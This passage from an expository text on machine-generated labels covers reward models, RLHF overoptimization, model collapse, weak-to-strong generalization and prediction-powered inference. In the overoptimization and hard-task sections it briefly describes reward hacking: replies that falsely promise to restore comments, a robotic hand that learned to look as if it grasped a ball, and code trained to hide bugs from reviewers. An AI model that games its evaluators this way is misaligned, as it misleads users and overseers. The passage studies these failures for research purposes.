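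## What changes when the labels train the AI system that produces the next data?

New users and new slang change the forum's comments whatever the labeller does. But when developers use machine labels to train a system that writes text, the labels influence what the system writes next.

Suppose the forum uses a language model to write replies to people whose comments the moderators removed. There is no single correct reply, so the moderators compare pairs of replies to the same person and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score r. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

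P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the moderators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward model is an amplifier because it turns a limited number of comparisons into scores for any number of new replies. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the software sends the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the language model to write replies that score well.

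*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists five public collections of human comparisons, with 17,000 to 118,000 pairs each. The paper's best reward model matched human choices on an average of 71% of pairs across four collections, which is within the 60–75% range at which two people typically agree on such comparisons.

### AI feedback

A language model can also supply the comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trained for harmlessness using a model's judgements based on a list of written principles. A 2023 method called RLAIF also replaced human comparisons with a model's.

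Cui and colleagues did this with 64,000 prompts. They had four models, drawn at random from a group of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4 then scored all 256,000 responses for truthfulness, helpfulness and two other qualities, which yielded 340,000 comparisons.

A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with people on 66.8% of pairs, and adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%. But the added comparisons came from three of the four collections used for testing. On the fourth, agreement rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have improved the reward model's fit to particular collections more than its ability to predict human preferences in general.

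### Spreading a small seed of preferences

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, started with 2,000 labelled comparisons and had a language model label its own responses to new prompts. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's own probabilities then imply a score for response y to prompt x:

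r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the current model's probability of writing the response, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. The method works like this:

1. Train the language model on the 2,000 comparisons.
2. Have it write two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts, and label the one with the higher score as better.
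3. Train it on these machine labels, treating the least certain tenth as only 90% likely to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 20,000 new prompts and then with 30,000.

The 2,000 comparisons, 3.3% of the labels in the original dataset, produced 58,000 more. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4's, with and without an adjustment for the judge's bias towards long responses.

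| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 2,000 comparisons only | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| New labels from a fixed outside reward model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Spread Preference Annotation | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Similar model trained on the full dataset | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Much of the improvement in the raw win rate may come from longer responses, since the adjusted rate rose far less. The third round raised the raw rate from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the adjusted rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. That fall is small compared with the variation between different sets of 2,000 comparisons, but we would expect a fall if the model had started to overrate length.

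Kim and colleagues call the 2,000 labels human, but they come from the UltraFeedback data, which GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4 was also the final judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extend a small set of GPT-4's preferences to much more data, but leaves open whether this would work as well with people's preferences.

Labels from the fixed outside reward model worked about as well as the language model's own labels in the first round, but clearly worse in the second. Kim and colleagues suggest that the responses had moved away from the reward model's training data, while the language model's own score changed along with its responses. This is plausible, but the outside model had also learned from different preference data and may simply have agreed less with GPT-4.

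### Optimising towards the labeller's mistakes

Suppose one reply in 1,000 falsely promises to restore the removed comment, and the reward model gives such replies its highest scores. A random audit of 500 replies has only a 39% chance of including one, so it could easily miss the problem. If the software sends the highest-scoring of 16 replies, about 1.6% of people receive a false promise, and this rises to 63% if it chooses from 1,000.

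*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this as the alignment version of covariate shift. But unlike a change in the forum's users, which need not produce more of the cases the labeller gets wrong, optimisation selects for replies that the reward model overrates. A gold set from before the optimisation contains few of those replies, so it can't measure how accurate the scores are now.

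Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" labels. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, optimised a language model against each smaller one, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

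They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the system's outputs have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

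Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If its score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brings an average true gain of

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

points. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so quality would keep rising, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on outputs unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison the reward model learned from, but that stops being true once answers become very long.

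The small reward models became more robust when trained on more comparisons, but they learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. Penalising the system for moving away from its original outputs had the same effect as stopping early. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. Old gold labels may therefore help to choose between reward models, even if they can't show when to stop optimising.

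Results in real use may be worse than the curves show. The large and small reward models probably shared some mistakes, which the gold score would not reveal. People can also choose answers that only appear to be right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold labels.

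Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add an account of how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, true quality varies between responses with standard deviation σ, and the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a response in the comparisons is relevant to a new prompt. The reasoning is that the best of m random responses is about σ√(2 ln m) better than average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The amount of optimisation should likewise grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

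In experiments over that range, the peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The gold labels again came from a model, which had 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement with larger training sets may therefore come from their greater variety of prompts.

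### Training on earlier models' output

Repeated rounds cause a different problem when each model learns from text that the previous one wrote. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

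Chance alone can remove rare examples from the training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 comments and the next model trains only on those. An insult that appears in one comment in 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of being missing, even if the first model generates it at exactly the right rate. If it is missing, no later model can learn it from that data.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations became worse at predicting real text when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of it. The models in the second version also trained for twice as long, so the retained text may not account for the whole difference.

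In practice, developers often add new data to old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with replacing the data each time. They trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Error rose each round when the new model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed steady or fell when the output was added to it. The larger amount of data does not fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement set grew each round.

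They also analysed linear models trained on one another's predictions. If each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², because new predictions make up an ever smaller share of the data. The total is then at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error added in the first round.

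The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define collapse differently. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, even though rare features can still disappear. When they trained image models on accumulated photographs of faces, the error rose slowly and details such as glasses vanished. Losing rare features could be a serious failure for moderators who need to detect rare kinds of abuse, even if the average error hardly changed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

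Checking machine-written data before training on it can help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that a verified subset can be much better than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written set. But the standard for checking has to be broad enough. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selecting data that resemble a narrow local sample speeds up the loss of diversity.

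### Tasks that people cannot judge

The moderators can at least tell a good reply from a bad one. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) considers future AI systems that write software too large for any engineer to review in full. Nobody can supply reliable gold labels for such work, so the question is whether a capable system can learn the right behavior from poor labels.

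Researchers study this by using a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

Somerstep and colleagues are more pessimistic about plain fine-tuning. They prove that, in a simple theoretical setting, it has to trade one error for another. A strong model copies the weak labels' mistakes if it follows them closely, and doesn't learn the new behaviour if it stays close to its original answers. But their proof assumes that the model fits the answer to each prompt separately, so mistakes on similar prompts can't cancel out. This rules out the majority effect that lets a self-trained student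 beat its teacher, and may explain why Burns and colleagues' results look better.

Somerstep and colleagues' remedy is to show the strong model some weakly labelled examples in a prompt and have it write new labels, which then become the training data. In one test, a weak model answered questions like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, shown other examples of the weak model's answers, kept the pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman. The method depends on the strong model already knowing the answer, so the weak labels only have to show what kind of answer people want.

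*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them. This fits the earlier finding that the pattern of a supervisor's errors can matter more than how many there are.

In easy-to-hard generalization, the labels are reliable but cover only easy cases. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to select solutions to harder ones. In both studies, the researchers could check whether the method worked because they had the correct answers to the hard questions. Developers would not have such answers for software that nobody can review.

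Gold labels on easy tasks can still reveal a bad labeller, since one that misses obvious bugs in 20 lines of code is unlikely to be reliable on 20,000. Developers could also train the labeller on short programs and test it on the longest ones that people can still check. If its accuracy drops steadily with length, they have good reason to distrust its labels on longer programs.

A flat trend is weaker evidence, because a labeller could have learned to recognise either correct code or code that looks correct to a reviewer. On short programs the two are nearly the same, so either labeller would get almost perfect scores. On long programs, a system trained with the labeller that recognises correct-looking code could learn to hide its bugs. The developers could not tell which labeller they had by testing more short programs, however many they used.

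### Fresh labels on current outputs

Where people can judge the outputs, they can compare the system's latest replies and retrain the reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, the final gold score should rise by

β · d · log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

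In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds with small language models, adding 1,000 comparisons of current responses each round. Heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting point after the first round, but the score stayed positive under heavy optimisation after the fourth, provided that each round restarted from the original language model. Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also improved greatly on the first round. Since the first round also used 1,000 comparisons, that improvement must have come from the newer responses. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

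Fresh labels did not reliably repair a model that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's model instead of restarting, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. In all these tests, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. Human labels are noisier, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

A cheaper option is to reweight the old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to responses that the current system is more likely to write, and periodically retrains the reward model. The method clearly outperformed the usual ones in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Like any importance weighting, it can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the old comparisons.

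Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* that it is generally better to label pairs with similar scores than random pairs, and to label more pairs in early rounds. If the moderators can collect some new labels, they can use this advice to choose pairs for training, but they still need a random sample to check the system.

For example, they could compare 100 random replies from the latest system with replies from the original one, without knowing which is which. Suppose the reward model's scores predict that the new replies will win 80 of the comparisons, but the moderators prefer them in only 50. The 95% interval for the true win rate is 40% to 60%, so the reward model has clearly overrated the new replies. Given what happened in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the developers should add the new comparisons to the old ones, retrain the reward model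 and restart from the original system.

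## When do amplified labels beat the gold labels alone?

Every method so far has used some human labels, whether to train the labeller, choose a prompt, set a threshold or correct a total. A fair test compares each method with using the same labels directly. If the forum's moderators have labelled 1,000 comments, they could train an ordinary classifier on them, or calculate the abuse rate from them, without any machine labels. A method that needs no labelled training data but is tuned on 500 gold comments uses as many human labels as a classifier trained on those 500.

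### Training on the validation labels

This comparison started a dispute about weak supervision. Developers usually tune weak supervision methods on a small set of clean validation labels. In 2023, critics trained models on those labels instead, and most of the advantage of the more sophisticated methods disappeared, even with only five clean examples per class. On many standard benchmarks, fine-tuning on 50 correct labels matched or beat some weak supervision methods.

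Defenders of weak supervision replied in 2025 that the benchmarks were too simple. Ordinary supervised training often needed more than 1,000 human labels to match weak supervision when the tasks had many classes of uneven size and required expert knowledge, and the labelling functions were carefully written.

Whether amplified labels beat the gold labels alone can depend on the number of classes and how rare they are. Fifty labels may be enough to teach a pretrained model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but with 50 classes they provide only one example per class on average. A random sample of 1,000 items may contain very few examples of a rare class that an expert could describe in a single rule. But writing rules takes time. If the moderators could label 200 comments in the time it takes to write ten good rules, the gold-only baseline should include those 200 labels.

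Pretraining has made using the gold labels alone a stronger option. A pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about which items are similar, which is much of what it would gain from self-training. Fine-tuning a pretrained vision model on the labelled images alone often matches semi-supervised methods that also use the unlabelled ones.

Amplification has a clearer advantage when the labeller has information that the gold set doesn't contain. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 human labels to adjust GPT-4's prompt, then trained a student on GPT-4's labels. The student performed almost as well as one trained on 1,000 human labels, so GPT-4's existing knowledge replaced nearly 750 human labels.

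### Why the advantage can run out

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They also tried replacing doubtful machine labels with human ones, choosing either the labels Qwen was least certain about or those that changed when the prompt contained different examples. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

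| Training labels | Film reviews | Products | Party manifestos | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| Qwen | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen, least certain labels replaced | 93.3 | 91.8 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, inconsistent labels replaced | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 |

According to the paper's summary, these fixes recovered 60–75% of the gap to human labels. That is roughly right for the second fix, which recovered 57–84% depending on the task. The first fix left accuracy slightly lower on three of the four tasks, by about as much as accuracy varied between training runs, so it probably achieved little. A language model can be certain of a wrong label, and such labels stay in the training data.

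The comparison model had a human label for every training text, so the test did not compare equal budgets. It shows what is lost by replacing human labels, but not whether the human labels used in the fixes would have helped more on their own.

The students trained on Qwen's labels also stopped improving early as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

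error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)].

Here P is the correct probability of each label for a text, P_S is the labeller's estimate and P̂ is the student's. More machine labels reduce the second term by bringing the student closer to the labeller, but they don't change the first. With human labels, there is no first term. Machine labels can therefore be better while human labels are scarce, but worse once there are enough of them. How many are enough depends on how systematic the labeller's errors are.

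### When a poor labeller still helps

Zhou studied where the balance tips for a fixed predictor of a numerical quantity. If its mean squared error is at most δ², the lowest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case is roughly proportional to

min{δ², n^(−2β/(2β + d))},

where n is the number of gold labels, d the number of input features, and β the smoothness of the correction that the predictor needs. The first term is the error from trusting the predictor, and the second is the error from learning the correction from gold labels.

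The second term shrinks much more slowly when there are more features. With β = 2, halving it takes about 2.4 times as many labels with one feature, but 64 times as many with 20. So even a mediocre predictor can be hard to improve on when the inputs are complicated and gold labels are few.

Zhou's method learns a correction from some gold labels and uses others to decide whether to apply it. The simulations compare its mean squared error with those of the predictor alone and a model trained only on gold labels.

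| Features | Gold labels | Predictor alone | Predictor with optional correction | Gold labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.097 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.250 | 0.146 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.489 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.994 | 1.007 | 0.489 |

In the second row, the predictor's error was 12 times that of the gold-only model, yet the corrected predictor beat both. The original predictor's errors were large but followed a pattern simple enough to learn from 20 labels. In the last row, the errors were too complicated to learn from 100 labels, and the method did twice as badly as gold labels alone.

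Zhou calls the method safe only in the sense that it should do little worse than the predictor. The method chooses only between the predictor and its corrected version, so it can't discard the predictor. A weighted average of the predictor and the gold-only model had an error of 0.485 in the last row. The moderators could protect themselves by including a gold-only classifier among the candidates they compare on held-out comments.

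### How many gold labels is a million machine labels worth?

For a total, the comparison can be exact. If the gold comments are a random sample of the pool, they already give an unbiased estimate, and the machine labels can only make it more precise. With a very large pool and the best weight on the machine labels, prediction-powered inference makes n gold labels as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

gold labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between correct and machine labels. For the forum's original labeller, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, ρ² is 0.51.

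| Method, with 500 gold comments | Standard error | Equivalent number of gold labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 1.34 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.32 points | 514 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1.06 points | 807 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.94 points | 1,014 |

A million machine labels therefore at most double the value of the gold set, and ten million would do no better. For each gold label to be worth ten, the machine labels would need a correlation of 0.95 with the gold labels. If half the comments were abusive and the labeller were equally accurate on both classes, that correlation would require 97.4% accuracy.

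The Rogan–Gladen correction gains almost nothing here. Lee and colleagues work out when it beats the same number of human labels used directly. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the condition for a large gold set and an unlimited pool is

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ θ(1 − θ),

where θ is the true share. Dividing either side by the number of gold labels gives the variance of the corresponding estimate, with the corrected one on the left. The right side is largest when θ is 50%, and the labeller then needs an accuracy of at least 85.4%. For rarer classes the requirement is stricter. It is about 93% when one comment in ten is abusive and 98% when one in fifty is.

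Lee and colleagues checked whether seven language models met the condition when judging which of two chatbot answers was better, with people's votes on Chatbot Arena as the gold labels. None did, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another collection of such comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was the only one of four judges to meet it.

Better judges may not be enough on Chatbot Arena, because the votes themselves are inconsistent. If two people agree on a share a of comparisons, no judge can match individual votes more than

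½[1 + √(2a − 1)]

of the time. With a = 75%, the top of the typical range given earlier, this limit is 85.4%, exactly the accuracy that the correction needs at best. If people agree less often than that, even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would fail the test.

The 85% threshold applies only to this correction. Even below it, Rogan–Gladen may be worth using when the share of abuse differs between the gold set and the pool, because the gold labels alone would then estimate the gold set's share rather than the pool's, however precise the estimate.

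### What small gold sets change

*PPI++*, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, is never worse than gold labels alone in large samples because it includes them as a special case. With a very large pool, its variance is

[Var(y) − 2λ·Cov(y, f) + λ²·Var(f)] / n,

where y is the correct label, f the machine label and λ the weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the variance from gold labels alone, so the lowest point of the curve cannot be higher than that.

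The moderators have to estimate the best λ from the gold labels, and a poor estimate adds noise. For normally distributed data, standard theory implies that the tuned estimate beats the gold labels alone only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 gold labels and 0.04 with 500. With 20 labels, a worthless labeller increases the variance by only about 6%.

A more serious problem with a tiny gold set is that the confidence interval can be wrong. If a labeller is 95% accurate, there is a 36% chance that it makes no mistakes on 20 gold comments. The labeller then looks perfect, and the usual formula gives a standard error close to zero.

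Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that gains from *PPI++* are often small or negligible in practice, partly because it applies a single weight, λ, to the whole pool. In their example, predictions rise with the true value for items above the average and fall with it for items below. The overall correlation is zero, so the best λ is zero and *PPI++* ignores the predictions. Using only the predictions for items above the average reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the gold items and the pool. Xu and Sun develop a method that finds the useful region from the data.

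### Testing hypotheses

Researchers testing a hypothesis care more about reaching the right conclusion than about how precise an estimate is. Baumann and colleagues tested simple hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a result based on machine labels as wrong if it differed from the result based on human labels for all the texts.

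The error rate of about 31% reported earlier for the strongest models gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Some of these disagreements mean little, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error. Errors were most likely near the significance threshold but remained common far from it.

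The paper's main claim is that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 machine labels, but no task used more than about 10,000 texts, and the claim concerns only false positives. Human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, but a small sample can avoid them by detecting very little. Suppose 13% of comments on the forum's sports board are abusive, compared with 7% on its politics board. With 50 gold comments from each board, a standard test would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 400 from each.

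Statistical corrections involve a similar trade-off. Baumann and colleagues tried design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. The second method sends people the items that the machine labeller is most likely to get wrong and adjusts the weight given to the machine's labels. With as few as 100 human labels, it brought false positives down to the intended 5%. But the corrections increased misses by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels uncorrected. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected labels make the error bars too narrow, so tests find more real differences as well as more false ones.

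With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the best trade-off between false positives and misses, and reduced the overall risk to about 20%. In theory, a well-tuned correction is never worse than gold labels alone, but that result applies to large samples, and even 1,000 labels may contain few examples of a rare class. The human labels also had an advantage that the forum's would lack, because they covered up to 70% of a task's texts and so resembled the full collection more closely than 1,000 comments would resemble a million. When people could label only very few texts, adding labels from a strong model could reduce the overall risk.

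Machine labels also make it easier to get a desired result deliberately, because trying another model or prompt is far faster and less expensive than hiring new annotators. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70%.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their models and prompts, committing to them publicly before the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration does not prevent this kind of p-hacking. A researcher can try 20 prompts in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. The paper's title suggests registering the analysis for a model that nobody can have tried yet.

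### Do newer models change the verdict?

The 18 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, which are all well behind the models of late 2026, so the rate for current models may well be lower than 31%. Larger models in the study did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's risk only from 37% to 32%. Newer models weren't always better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had a risk of 35%, compared with 32% for the same size of Qwen 2.5.

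Later evidence on labelling is mixed. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5-chat scored an F1 of 0.80 against expert labels for features such as metaphor and political language, barely above GPT-4o's 0.79. F1 measures labelling accuracy, which only loosely predicts whether conclusions drawn from the labels will be wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that frontier models still disagree, so an estimate can depend on which model the researcher picks.

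High accuracy isn't enough to prevent false findings when a large pool of labels is used without a correction. In the earlier example, the labeller's specificity differed by four points between two equally abusive boards, but a far smaller gap can mislead. If a better labeller catches 90% of the abuse on both boards, and its specificity is 98% on one and 97.86% on the other, a standard test still has about an even chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

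Better models help more when the moderators also correct the estimate. With a labeller that had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the forum's 500 gold comments would be equivalent to about 3,400 gold comments used alone, compared with 1,014 with the original labeller.
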